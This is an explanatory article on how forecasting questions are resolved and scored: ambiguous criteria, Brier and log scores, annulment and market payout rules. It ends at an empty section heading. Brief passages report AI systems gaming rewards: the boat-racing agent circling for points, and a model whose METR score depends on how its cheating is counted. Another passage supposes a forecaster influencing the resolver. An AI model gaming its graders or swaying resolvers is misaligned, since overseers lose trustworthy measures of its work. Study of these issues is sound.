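# Ambiguous resolution criteria and disputes over how forecasts are scored against real-world outcomes

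## How is a forecast scored against what happened?

A forecasting question is about the future and has a fixed set of possible answers, such as Yes and No. People or computer programs give each answer a probability or bet on the answers. Later, someone checks what happened and records one answer as correct. This answer is called the question's resolution, and all scores and payouts are based on it.

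Metaculus, a forecasting platform started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, asks users for probabilities and scores how well they do. Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where users instead trade contracts on outcomes. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, anyone can create a market on the site, and everyone bets with "mana", a play currency that users can't convert to cash. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, while Kalshi is a centralized exchange that files its contract terms with the US derivatives regulator.

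### One question from start to finish

The title of Manifold's question *Will the US unemployment rate be above 4.5% in April 2026?* leaves a good deal open, because the US government publishes more than one unemployment rate. The resolution criteria, the written rules for which events count as which answer, settle most of what the title leaves open. The question resolves Yes if the official rate for April (the headline, seasonally adjusted figure known as U-3) is strictly greater than 4.5%, so exactly 4.5% means No. The resolution source, the publication that counts as evidence, is the monthly "Employment Situation" release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

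The Manifold market had a closing date of April 30, and at one point its traders put the chance of Yes at 10%. By the end of April the month's unemployment was, in one sense, already a fact, but nobody could look up the rate until May 8, when the BLS published its estimate from a survey of households. Predictsix's *Will the Unemployment Rate fall below its current level of 4.3%* (2026), a question about the same release on a small forecasting app, gives the figure as 4.3%. Whoever resolves the market only has to compare that figure with the 4.5% threshold. Because it isn't above 4.5%, Manifold's criteria lead to No.

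Even in this easy case, the number of people out of work in April, the BLS estimate, and the answer the platform recorded are three different things, and only the recorded answer is used to score forecasts.

The criteria are also ambiguous in calling for "final, non-revised data". If the BLS later revised its April figure across the 4.5% line, traders could argue over which word should take precedence. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for May 2025?* (2024) avoids this by using the rate as first released. It also separates the month it measures from the report's release date. Forecasting stopped on May 31, 2025, and the BLS had scheduled the release for June 6.

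Forecasters often wait much longer than that. A Metaculus question by Tamay (2021) on the unemployment rate for December 2021 opened in February of that year and closed to new forecasts on May 31. It resolved on January 7, 2022, at 3.9%, well below the 4.77% the community had predicted.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. The criteria define what forecasters are predicting and how the platform will score them, and forecasters accept those terms by taking part. If the background text on a question page conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence. Polymarket similarly resolves a market according to its rules, even though the title describes the question. Metaculus considers a question good if a group of people reading it should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome meets the terms. If two careful readers reach different but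 reasonable interpretations, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. The forecasts also become less useful to everyone else, since they are partly answers to different questions. When the criteria can't produce a fair answer, Metaculus may close the question without scoring anyone.

### Points

The simplest common scoring formula is the Brier score. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives it as (Y − q)², where q is the probability the forecaster gave to Yes and Y is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. The score is a penalty, so lower is better.

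Consider a forecaster who said 90%. If the resolver records Yes, the penalty is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, which is close to perfect. If the resolver records No, it is (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, which is terrible. Someone who said 50% gets 0.25 either way and has no reason to care who resolves the question or how. In general the gap between the two possible penalties is 2q − 1 for any forecast above 50%, so it is 0.2 at a forecast of 60% and 0.8 at a forecast of 90%. Confident forecasters have the most riding on the record. (Some published Brier scores are twice as large. As scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains, the version of the formula for questions with several answers adds up the squared errors for all of them, and this doubles the result when there are only two.)

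The error is squared because simply scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the right answer would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die. The true chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but under the simple rule a forecaster who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.8. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, avoids this problem because forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

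It's easy to check that the Brier score is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes Yes has probability p and reports q. The penalty they expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The slope of this expression in q is 2(q − p), which is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely and reports 90% expects a penalty of 0.09. Reporting 80% or 100% raises the expected penalty to 0.10.

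But p here is the probability that the resolver will *record* Yes, because the formula uses the recorded answer. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that an event will happen and thinks there is a 5% chance that the resolver will get the answer wrong, whether or not the event happens. The chance of a recorded Yes is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so a forecast of 86% minimizes their expected penalty. The scoring rule therefore rewards forecasters for reporting their probability of a recorded Yes, which can differ from their probability of the event if they think the resolver might make a mistake.

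Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is also proper and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. On its Baseline score, where 0 means no better than chance and higher is better, a 90% forecast scores +85 if the question resolves Yes and −232 if it resolves No. At 99%, the figures are +99 and −564. The median Baseline score on Yes-or-No questions was +17 as of November 2023. If a 90% forecast stands for the whole time a question is open, the two possible resolutions therefore differ by 317 points, more than eighteen times that median.

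Metaculus pays tournament prizes according to Peer scores, which measure how much better each forecaster did than the others on the same question. These scores add up to zero across a question's forecasters, so if a changed resolution lowers some forecasters' scores, it raises others' by the same total.

### Payouts

A prediction market pays traders based on the recorded answer. According to Kalshi's *Market Settlement*, each Yes contract pays its holder $1 if the outcome is Yes, and each No contract pays $1 if the outcome is No. The losing side gets nothing. Polymarket's tokens pay out the same way.

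People read prices as probabilities because traders push prices toward their own estimates. If a contract that pays $1 for Yes costs 50 cents, a trader who thinks Yes has a 60% chance values it at 60 cents and expects to make 10 cents on average by buying it. Such traders keep buying until the price rises to match their estimate. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of how blockchain prediction markets work, treats the price as a proxy for probability. For example, a price of $0.54 stands for a 54% chance. One reason to be careful with this proxy is that a contract has two prices, the highest anyone will pay and the lowest anyone will accept, and these can be far apart in a thinly traded market.

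A trader who buys Yes at 90 cents makes 10 cents if the resolver records Yes and loses 90 cents if the resolver records No. Unlike a forecaster waiting to be scored, the trader can also sell before the question is resolved. The new buyer's payout still depends on the answer the resolver records, so doubts about the wording or the resolver can move the price long before the resolution.

Rahman and colleagues also discuss where the payout money comes from. A bookmaker promises to pay winners but may not have the funds. A prediction market sets aside enough to cover every possible outcome from the first trade, so winners are paid with losing traders' money or from a fund with a fixed limit. The operator therefore has no need to fight a payout, as some bookmakers have done. Traders do have a reason to fight, because a single decision determines which of two groups gets the pot.

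### Who records the answer

The resolver is whoever applies the criteria, often the platform's own staff. Only administrators can resolve public questions on Metaculus, although the criteria for a few questions it considers especially important leave the decision to a named person or group called a Resolution Council. Kalshi resolves its own markets. Its *Market Outcomes* stresses the company's "meticulous adherence" to each contract's written rules and source, and its *Market FAQs* adds that the markets team may wait if the source agency delays or revises its data. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* says less formally that a staff member with good judgment decides whether the situation meets the criteria. Both accounts can be true, because an unemployment figure needs hardly any judgment, while a question about whether a politician is "out of power" may need a lot.

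On Manifold, the person who created a market resolves it and is free to use their own judgment. This allows questions that no outsider could settle, such as whether the creator will enjoy something. Manifold's guidance allows moderators to correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria. If the criteria are open to interpretation, moderators should normally leave the creator's decision alone, even if the case for it is weak. There are exceptions for creators who profit from an ambiguous call and either look fraudulent or have done it before.

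Polymarket lets anyone propose an answer to a question. The proposer puts up a bond, typically $750, and loses it if the proposal is wrong or too early. If nobody challenges the proposal within two hours, it becomes the resolution. Repeated challenges send the question to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA. Most prediction-market firms instead sort out disputes themselves, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*.

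A program resolves some markets. Polymarket has short-term markets on whether the price of an asset such as bitcoin will go up or down over, say, an hour. A data service called Chainlink supplies an average price for the start and another for the end, and software compares them. If the final price is equal to or higher than the first, the market resolves Up. The same prices always give the same result, and there is no stage for proposing or disputing it. People still make the choices that matter, but they make them all beforehand: which price feed to use, how to average it, and how to treat a tie.

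### Grading AI systems by outcomes

The same method works when the forecaster is an AI system. An outcome-based grader is any procedure that scores a prediction, a plan or an AI system by what people or programs later record as having happened. One task in *Futurex Online*, a collection of forecasting tasks for AI agents, is to forecast the revenue of the chipmaker Analog Devices in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. The task resolves in August 2026, and the agent must return only the exact published number.

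This kind of scoring is appealing because people can check a forecast without understanding it. Whether the agent built an elaborate model of the semiconductor market or just guessed, a person with no knowledge of semiconductors or accounting can compare its number with the company's report. If the agent gets the task before the report comes out, it also can't have memorized the answer.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes becomes more valuable as AI systems get better. People who grade a system on its reasoning have to follow that reasoning, and a system that knows more than they do could mislead them with an argument that sounds right but isn't. Grading by outcomes seems to avoid this problem because the grader doesn't have to judge the argument. Developers can use the resulting scores to both test and train a system. However, they have to wait for the outcome, and a single question reveals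 little about a forecaster's skill, since an event that a good forecaster gives a 90% chance should still fail to happen one time in ten.

The Analog Devices task asks for the *published* revenue, and its grader checks forecasts against that figure alone. An event affects a score only if somebody has defined it in advance and a resolver has applied that definition to the evidence. This is as true for human forecasters as for AI systems. The process usually works smoothly for a company's revenue or the unemployment rate. It is less clear how far anyone can rely on the score when the definition doesn't fit what happened, when the resolver has a stake in the answer, or when the forecaster is capable enough to try to influence the definition or the resolver instead of improving the forecast.

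## Why can resolution criteria not cover every case?

The writer of a forecasting question has to describe an event that hasn't happened and name evidence that doesn't exist yet, usually in a few paragraphs. Careless drafting can produce a definition that doesn't fit the event, but even careful writers can't prevent every mismatch.

### How criteria fail

The problem is often a vague word. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give the example of whether one country will be "at war" with another. Governments rarely declare war now, preferring terms like "police actions" or "special military operations", so two people who agree on every fact about the fighting could still answer the question differently. Polymarket traders similarly disputed whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit.

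Resolution criteria sometimes seem clear until a case arises that nobody listed. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* includes a $100 bet from January 2017 between the blogger and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The blogger bet that no bot would beat professional StarCraft players in 2018. DeepMind's program AlphaStar then beat two of them, known as TLO and MaNa. But it may have won by entering commands faster than its opponents could, and the bet relied on an unstated assumption that the match would be fair in this respect. The blogger lists the result as "Unclear".

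The StarCraft bettors did foresee that "in 2018" could refer to either when a match was played or when it became public. They agreed to settle in May 2019 and to count anything that happened in 2018 but came out later. This mattered because AlphaStar played the matches in December 2018 and DeepMind announced them in January 2019.

Problems can also arise with the source used to resolve a question. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a contract on the betting exchange TradeSports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm both the launch and that the missile had left North Korean airspace. The department refused to comment because it treats such details as secret, and TradeSports resolved the contract No. A source may also be unable to collect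 the data. A government shutdown kept the BLS from running its household survey in October 2025, so there is no official US unemployment rate for that month. Or a source may keep publishing but change its method, so that the number no longer measures quite what it did when forecasting began.

Finally, the criteria may leave out what would count as proof. Nintil lists another $100 bet, on whether air pollution impairs cognitive function. The listing does not include a study, an effect size or a judge. Both sides agreed to drop the bet as "too undefined".

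### The cultured-meat bet

Several of these problems arose in a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris. They bet on whether, by the end of 2021, some restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product (meat grown from cells instead of taken from a slaughtered animal) at a menu price below $100.

By the end of 2020 there were two candidates. One was 1880, a private members' club in Singapore that served chicken nuggets from Eat Just. The nuggets were about 70% cultured meat, and the club charged S$23 (roughly US$17) for two nugget dishes, according to *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021), a post that checks old forecasts about the industry. The other was The Chicken, a restaurant beside the factory of the Israeli company SuperMeat. SuperMeat had been serving meals there since October 2020, but it gave them away while it waited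 for regulators to approve sales, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *First lab-grown chicken nuggets just hit restaurants in Singapore* (2021).

The bet's numerical terms were easy to apply, since $17 is less than $100 and 70% is most of a nugget. The words "restaurant", "sell" and "regularly" were harder. The Chicken was more clearly a restaurant than the club, but it didn't sell the food. The club did, but it may not count as a restaurant because it admits only members, and it is doubtful whether it sold the nuggets regularly. A commenter on the forecasting post reports that at one stage the club offered only takeaway, claimed to have ten portions a week, for Thursday lunch, and twice failed to supply a volunteer who tried to order. By October 2021 it had stopped offering nuggets because of production delays.

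Gil points out that even "by the end of 2021" has two readings. The restaurant might have to be selling regularly in the period leading up to the deadline, or a regular run at any earlier time might be enough. The date of the first sale is also ambiguous. Prepared Foods' *Good Meat Cultured Chicken Arrives in a Restaurant Kitchens* (2020) reported on December 16 that Eat Just had made its first commercial sale, to the club. The first sale in the restaurant came on December 19. The three-day difference did not affect this bet, but it could have affected a bet on the date of the first sale.

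Gil was writing in July 2021, so the arbiter eventually took over before the bet's deadline. The arbiter had to make the terms more precise as well as apply them, and some of the evidence was already in. Any new definition of "regularly" would therefore have favored one bettor in a way that a definition from 2016 would not have. Gil adds that the arbiter wasn't sure the decision was correct even after making it.

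Looser wording can make a question easier to answer. The title of Metaculus' *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* uses "serving" where the bet had "regularly sells". The question drew 678 forecasters and resolved Yes.

Ambiguity like this can decide a single bet without changing the overall judgment of whether an industry's forecasts are reliable. The forecasting post resolved 65 predictions about when cultured meat would reach the market. It counted 56 as wrong, all of them too optimistic, and nine as plausibly right. Some of the nine are right only on a literal reading. For example, the cultured-meat scientist Mark Post said in 2017 that he was "at least three years" from selling a product, which would be true even if he never sold one. According to the post, other interpretations would change some results but probably wouldn't change the totals by an order of magnitude.

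### Open texture and incomplete contracts

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that longer definitions can't settle every case. He distinguished vagueness, which more precise rules can remove, from what he called open texture, which they can't. "Heap" is vague because people are unsure about many actual piles of sand, and a rule about the number of grains could fix that. People rarely hesitate over "cat", but it still has open texture. Waismann asked what we would say about a creature that looked like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size, or that came back to life after dying. Our rules for using the word don't cover such a creature, and if we added one that did, we could think of another creature that the new rule didn't cover.

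H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule forbidding vehicles in a park plainly applies to an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are partly undecided as a result. Until someone brings a toy car to the park, lawmakers haven't had to choose between a quiet park and children's enjoyment of it.

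Hart's point about aims explains why asking drafters what they meant often doesn't help. The StarCraft bettors could have been interested in whether a program would out-think a human player or simply in whether it would win. Before AlphaStar, these seemed so similar that the bet didn't distinguish between them.

Economists came to a similar view of contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews decades of work on why people don't write such contracts. It gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The parties surely don't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, but the seemingly complete promise makes no exception for either case.

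Many of the reasons they give apply directly to forecasting. People can't imagine every contingency, and looking for more takes effort. Complicated terms also take more work to enforce. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so a drafter can't ask for a thorough investigation. Some facts can be observed, but whoever enforces the contract can't verify them. In the North Korean missile case, the Pentagon presumably knew where the missile went, but TradeSports couldn't get it to say so. And a party who notices a gap may keep quiet because the knowledge is valuable. A trader, for example, can profit by betting on a flaw in a market's rules instead of reporting it. According to Gil, Polymarket has tried to counter this by offering bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who find flaws in its criteria.

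If a contract must have gaps, it matters who decides what happens in them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart made this the center of their theory of the firm in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). In their account, the owner of an asset has the right to decide how to use it in any case the contract leaves out. The resolver of a forecasting question has the equivalent right to decide cases that the question's criteria leave out.

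Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to AI systems. The reward function, the formula used to score a system's behavior, plays the role of the contract. In one case, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle and hit targets for points without finishing the race. The designers had chosen a measure that usually went along with winning, but in this case it didn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

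They also note that courts and shared customs supply terms that the parties to a contract never wrote, so no one needs a clause about rotten peas. A reward function has no such support unless its designers find a way to build it in. Forecasters fall between these two cases because they usually understand what the person asking the question wanted to know, but their scores depend on what the resolver records.

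### Letter and intent

When the text of a question and its purpose suggest different resolutions, the resolver has to decide which to follow. The LessWrong post *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* compares this choice to one in accounting. American accounting standards consist largely of detailed rules, while international ones rely more on principles such as consistency and good faith. Rule-writers try to settle cases in advance, and clever accountants then look for loopholes. Under principles, someone has to decide more when a case comes up, and everyone else has to trust that person's judgment.

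Rules are also more predictable. In the post's example, a camera can enforce a speed limit, but a person has to interpret a ban on "unsafe" driving. Forecasters tend to want rules for this reason, but the people who read the forecasts have different interests. A reader might want to know how many people will catch COVID-19 in the first half of 2020, while the criteria count only confirmed cases. Those depend heavily on how quickly a country rolls out tests, so a forecaster could do well on the question by knowing a lot about test manufacturing.

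In the discussion below the post, its author proposes that intent should decide the resolution when the wording is ambiguous, but not when it is clear. Metaculus has followed the second part of this rule. One of its contest questions asked whether Democrats would have a majority in the US Senate and required them to hold 51 seats. They won 50 and controlled the chamber through the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Most people would call that a majority, but the administrators applied the 51-seat requirement.

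A commenter objects that wording clear to one person may not be clear to another. They also think uncertainty about how a question will resolve hurts forecasters more than a more faithful answer helps anyone, and they say they became less comfortable with Polymarket after it, in their opinion, changed the criteria of a US election market. The objection about clarity is reasonable, because one of the post's own examples fits its proposed rule poorly. In that example, a question names source X, which shuts down and recommends source Y. The wording is clear, but the post favors using Y because the question was about the world and not about a particular website. Under the proposed rule, people who disagree about an answer can therefore also disagree about whether the text was clear.

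Drafters can try to prevent the conflict with narrower criteria, but these can exclude outcomes that readers care about. The post's example is H.R.2280, a bill on straw purchases of firearms, in which one person buys a gun for another. It's easy to check whether Democrats pass H.R.2280 with 51 votes in the Senate, but Congress might fold the bill into a larger one or pass a moderate Republican's version instead. Suppose the bill has a 5% chance of passing by itself and there is a further 20% chance that its contents become law some other way. The right forecast on the narrow question is 5%, but the chance that the law will change is 25%. A forecast on any bill "such as" H.R.2280 would be closer to 25%, but a resolver would then have to decide which bills are similar enough to count.

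Gil explains that when a question's wording doesn't match what it was meant to ask, who is harmed depends on whether forecasters see the mismatch coming. If they do, they forecast the literal wording, and the person who asked gets an answer to a different question. If they don't, the forecasts are useful but some forecasters lose unfairly. The missile contract was mostly the second kind, since traders seem to have assumed that the Pentagon would confirm any launch. Gil therefore thinks some ambiguity can be worth keeping if a trusted arbiter will follow what the question was meant to ask. This does forecasters little harm as long as they can predict the arbiter's decision, which is least likely in the unusual cases where an arbiter is most needed.

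Metaculus' long-running question about "weakly general AI" shows how far precise criteria can drift over several years. People who look at it mostly want to know when one AI system will be able to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. Since nobody can check that directly, the question requires a single system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test, in which judges converse with a program and a person and try to tell them apart, of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award;
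- a score of at least 90% on a demanding set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret;
- a 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

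The system must also be unified, so that it can, for instance, explain its answer to an SAT problem. Developers can't just bundle four specialized programs together.

Each test was a reasonable stand-in when the question opened in 2020. But the Loebner Prize has since lapsed, so its judges can't say what would win it. The limit on SAT exams was meant to rule out memorization, but developers now train large models on so much internet text that a model could easily have seen more than ten exams, and outsiders usually can't check. Such a model might fail this condition however good it is at mathematics. A company with a very capable system also has little reason to spend time on the Atari game. The question's answer therefore depends partly on when someone runs and documents four older tests, and a reader who takes the forecast as a date for general AI could be off by years.

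### Numbers with more than one value

Asking about a number helps avoid these arguments when people already agree on what it counts. The unemployment question works well in ordinary months because the BLS settled long ago what counts as unemployed. Measurements of AI systems are much newer, and the people who make them are still deciding what to count.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is the model's time horizon. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A forecasting question on whether METR would find a time horizon above 24 hours for this model would have a named source, a defined quantity and an exact threshold. It would still have two answers,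 because 11.3 hours gives No and the other two figures give Yes. The dispute would be over whether a model that cheats to reach the required result has completed the task, much like the dispute over whether AlphaStar had really beaten its opponents.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a similar pair of results. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. A question about whether the model would score above 90% could again resolve yes or no, depending on which harness counted. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to use when comparing models, so a drafter could have avoided the problem by naming that harness,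 but only if they knew in advance that there would be two.

### What careful drafting achieves

Much of the standard advice on drafting questions is about planning for these failures. Metaculus tells question writers to define their terms, choose a source that will still exist at resolution, and name another in case it doesn't. It also asks them to imagine borderline cases and write down how each should resolve. To check the result, it recommends a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant who can see the future but not the writer's mind could tell if the criteria had been met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, so Metaculus suggests replacing it with several questions, such as whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings or whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency.

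None of those questions is quite what the author wanted to know, but together they cover more of it than any one does. But forecasters have limited time, and Gil warns that extra questions leave less attention for each one. *Open problems*, a page about building a dictionary of forecasting terms, discusses a related approach to words like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Authors could give each definition its own label, such as AGI.d1 and AGI.d2, so that forecasters at least know which one a question uses.

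Examples of what doesn't count are especially useful. The market *Will a cell cultured meat product be easily purchasable in the US* accepts a product sold in more than five stores of a major grocery chain, at more than ten specialty stores, or online with delivery. It excludes a piece of meat on eBay, a website with a waiting list, and a website that sells out after 24 hours. Such examples would have helped Dickens and Shlegeris a good deal with "regularly sells". Even so, the market's creator later had to add that a product in strictly limited supply wouldn't count.

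Default answers deal with cases that nobody can list. *When will I be able to buy cultured meat*, a market about the grocery chain Whole Foods, resolves to "Later than 2026" if nothing has happened by the time it closes, and to N/A if the chain ceases to exist first. Nintil's more recent bet, from December 2025, is on whether either of two clinical trials will show that a treatment slows cognitive decline by more than 40% compared with a placebo. It names the trials and the scale they use. The blogger wins if the trials end early because the treatment looks futile, and the bet is void if they end early for any other reason. These terms are a big improvement on those of a bet about whether pollution "impairs cognitive function".

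Drafting of this kind prevents many foreseeable arguments, although the text of a market's rules barely predicts whether traders will end up in a dispute. Such drafting can also make a question worse. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* gives the example of a clause under which, if a source stops publishing or changes its method, the resolver uses the last value published under the old method. The clause leaves nothing to argue about, but if a COVID-19 dashboard shut down halfway through the period, forecasters who had correctly predicted the number of cases would lose to those who had guessed too low.

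## When is a question annulled, and what does that do to the scores?

Closing a question without scoring anyone spares forecasters a bad score they didn't earn. But forecasters can often see that a question may end this way, and this changes what they should report while it is still open.

### Ambiguous and Annulled

Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't settle how they should count. Before introducing annulment in April 2023, it used "Ambiguous" for both cases, so an older question marked "Ambiguous" may have had either problem. With either resolution, forecasting stops and nobody gets a score.

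An Ambiguous resolution means there is no clear consensus about the facts. Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* drew 760 forecasters, who together gave Yes a 25% chance. Its criteria required at least 100 troops. Some Russian soldiers reached the city's Obolon district in February 2022, but no reliable source counted them, and the question resolved Ambiguous. The facts can also be missing because a source stops reporting them. Metaculus' *What will the average cost of a ransomware kit be in 2022?* (2022) relied on a figure from an annual Microsoft report, but Microsoft left the figure out that year. Metaculus normally replaces a lost source with an equivalent one, if one exists.

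Annulment is for questions that were badly specified or assumed something false. One Metaculus question asked for the Google Trends index of the newsletter company Substack at the end of 2022. Google Trends scales search interest from 0 to 100 relative to the peak in the period the user selects, so the same month can have different values, and the question didn't say which period to use. Another asked whether Facebook would add a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. The author didn't know that Facebook had already done so, and Metaculus closed the question without scoring it.

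Metaculus also annuls questions with what it calls imbalanced outcomes. These can resolve Yes if an event happens but have no clear way to resolve No if it doesn't. The Kyiv question developed this problem partway through the year. A large force entering the city would still have produced a clear Yes, but if none did, Metaculus couldn't fairly record No, because 100 troops might already have entered in February. Metaculus' *Will any prediction market cause users to lose at least $1M* (2020), which also resolved Ambiguous, may have had a similar problem. A single large hack could establish a Yes, but establishing a No would require checking users' losses on every prediction market.

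### The contest that didn't take place

In December 2016, Anthony posted the question *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* on Metaculus, asking whether the contest would show significant progress. The contest tested programs on pronoun puzzles like those in Metaculus' question about weakly general AI. In 2016 the best entries answered about 58% of the problems correctly, compared with more than 90% for people. The 72 forecasters put the chance of significant progress at 33%.

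The organizers planned to hold the next contest at an AI conference in early 2018 but canceled it because no program seemed likely to win. Commonsense Reasoning, the contest's website, lists the competition as "run" in 2016 but only "offered" in 2018. The question probably resolved as Ambiguous in June 2018 because there were no results to judge. Under the current policy it would be annulled, since what had happened was clear and the question had assumed that there would be a contest.

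The cancellation was also related to the answer. If programs had improved dramatically, the organizers would probably have gone ahead, and the question could have resolved Yes. Forecasters who doubted there would be much progress were right, but the lack of progress also kept them from getting a score.

Three days after that resolution, Anthony (2018), in *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, made the same assumption about the next contest. The community forecast a best score of 88.7%. The sponsor had withdrawn, the contest was not held, and this question also resolved Ambiguous. By then researchers had reported models that scored about 90% on a standard set of Winograd schemas, so the forecasters seem to have judged the technology very well, but they received no credit for it.

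### Correcting an answer, or appointing someone to give one

Metaculus can re-resolve a question rather than annul it if it later finds that the recorded answer was wrong given the information available at the time. Some resolution criteria provide for this in advance. For example, an election question might resolve on the first reported result, so that forecasters get their scores quickly, and then re-resolve in the rare case that the final count differs.

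Another way is to use a Resolution Council, which Metaculus reserves for questions it thinks could be in the platform's top 1% by impact. Metaculus may replace a member who is unavailable. A council makes it much less likely that the question will end without a score. The drawback is that forecasters have to predict the council's judgment as well as the event. The benefit probably outweighs this drawback for, for example, a question about whether an AI system has reached some level of ability, since experts may agree on the answer even when the written test has become outdated.

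Metaculus also encourages users to report problems early. It requires stronger evidence for complaints about unclear criteria made after a question has closed than for those made while people are still forecasting. Otherwise forecasters could keep quiet about a flaw until they knew whether an annulment would help them.

### How to forecast a question that may not count

The possibility of annulment changes the best forecast even under a proper scoring rule. Let y be the probability that the resolver records Yes, n the probability that they record No, and a the probability that they annul the question. A forecaster who reports q expects a Brier penalty of

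y(1 − q)² + nq² + a × 0.

The last term is zero because an annulled question has no penalty, whatever the forecaster said. The slope of the expression in q is 2[(y + n)q − y], which is zero when

q = y / (y + n).

The forecaster should report the probability of Yes among only the cases that will count. If the chances are 30% for Yes, 20% for No and 50% for annulment, the best report is 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%. Other proper scoring rules give the same result, including the logarithmic one that Metaculus uses.

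This can be far from the probability of the event. Suppose the event in this example has a 40% chance of happening, split into a 30% chance that it happens and the resolver records Yes, and a 10% chance that it happens and the resolver annuls the question. The 60% chance that it doesn't happen is split into 20% for a recorded No and 40% for annulment. The best report is still 60%, so forecasters should say the event will probably happen even though they believe it probably won't.

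The distortion comes from annulment being more likely when the event doesn't happen. If p is the probability of the event, a₁ the chance of annulment if it happens and a₀ the chance if it doesn't, then the best forecast satisfies

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − a₁) / (1 − a₀)].

When a₁ and a₀ are equal, the second factor is 1 and the forecaster should report p. A question with a 90% chance of annulment can therefore get honest forecasts, as long as that chance doesn't depend on the answer.

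The worst case is a question that can never resolve No. The expected penalty is then y(1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 100% for any y above zero. Someone who thinks the event has a 1% chance still does best by forecasting 100%, because they get a perfect score if it happens and no score if it doesn't. This is why Metaculus worries about imbalanced outcomes. It has to annul such a question whether or not the event happens, because annulling it only if the event doesn't happen would reward a forecast of 100%.

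Metaculus deliberately uses the same formula in its conditional questions. For example, a question might be whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today. Metaculus annuls the question if today is dry, so the best forecast is, as intended, the probability of rain tomorrow given that it rains today.

### Refunds and 50–50 payouts

Suppose a prediction market refunds what traders paid when a question has no answer. Someone who buys a Yes contract at price c gains 1 − c if the resolver records Yes, loses c if the resolver records No, and breaks even on a refund. If the chances of Yes and No are y and n, the buyer's expected profit is y(1 − c) − nc, which is zero when c = y / (y + n). With the same chances as before, the contract is worth 60 cents, so a refund affects prices in the same way that annulment affects forecasts.

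If the market instead pays 50 cents on each Yes and each No contract when the answer is unclear, a Yes contract is worth y + a/2 = 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, or 55 cents. The price therefore depends on the rule, even when traders agree completely about the facts.

| Yes recorded | No recorded | No answer | Best forecast, or price with a refund | Price with a 50–50 payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 55 cents |
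| 30% | 62% | 8% | 33% | 34 cents |
| 1% | 0% | 99% | 100% | 50.5 cents |

The second row uses 8% because roughly that share of Metaculus questions end without a score. At this level, the choice of rule hardly matters for a typical question, but it matters a great deal for the few that everyone can see are likely to be annulled. In the last row, a contract on an event that almost certainly won't happen trades at a dollar under one rule and about 50 cents under the other.

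Refunds can also cost more than the market holds. Suppose one trader buys Yes for 50 cents and another buys No for 50 cents, so the market holds $1. The first trader then sells the Yes contract to a third for 80 cents. Refunding the two people who now hold contracts would take $1.30. The missing 30 cents is the first trader's profit, and the market has to take it back from that trader, who may have thought the trade was finished. A 50–50 payout avoids this problem because it pays 50 cents on each contract, which always adds up to $1 for a Yes and a No.

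### Manifold's argument over N/A

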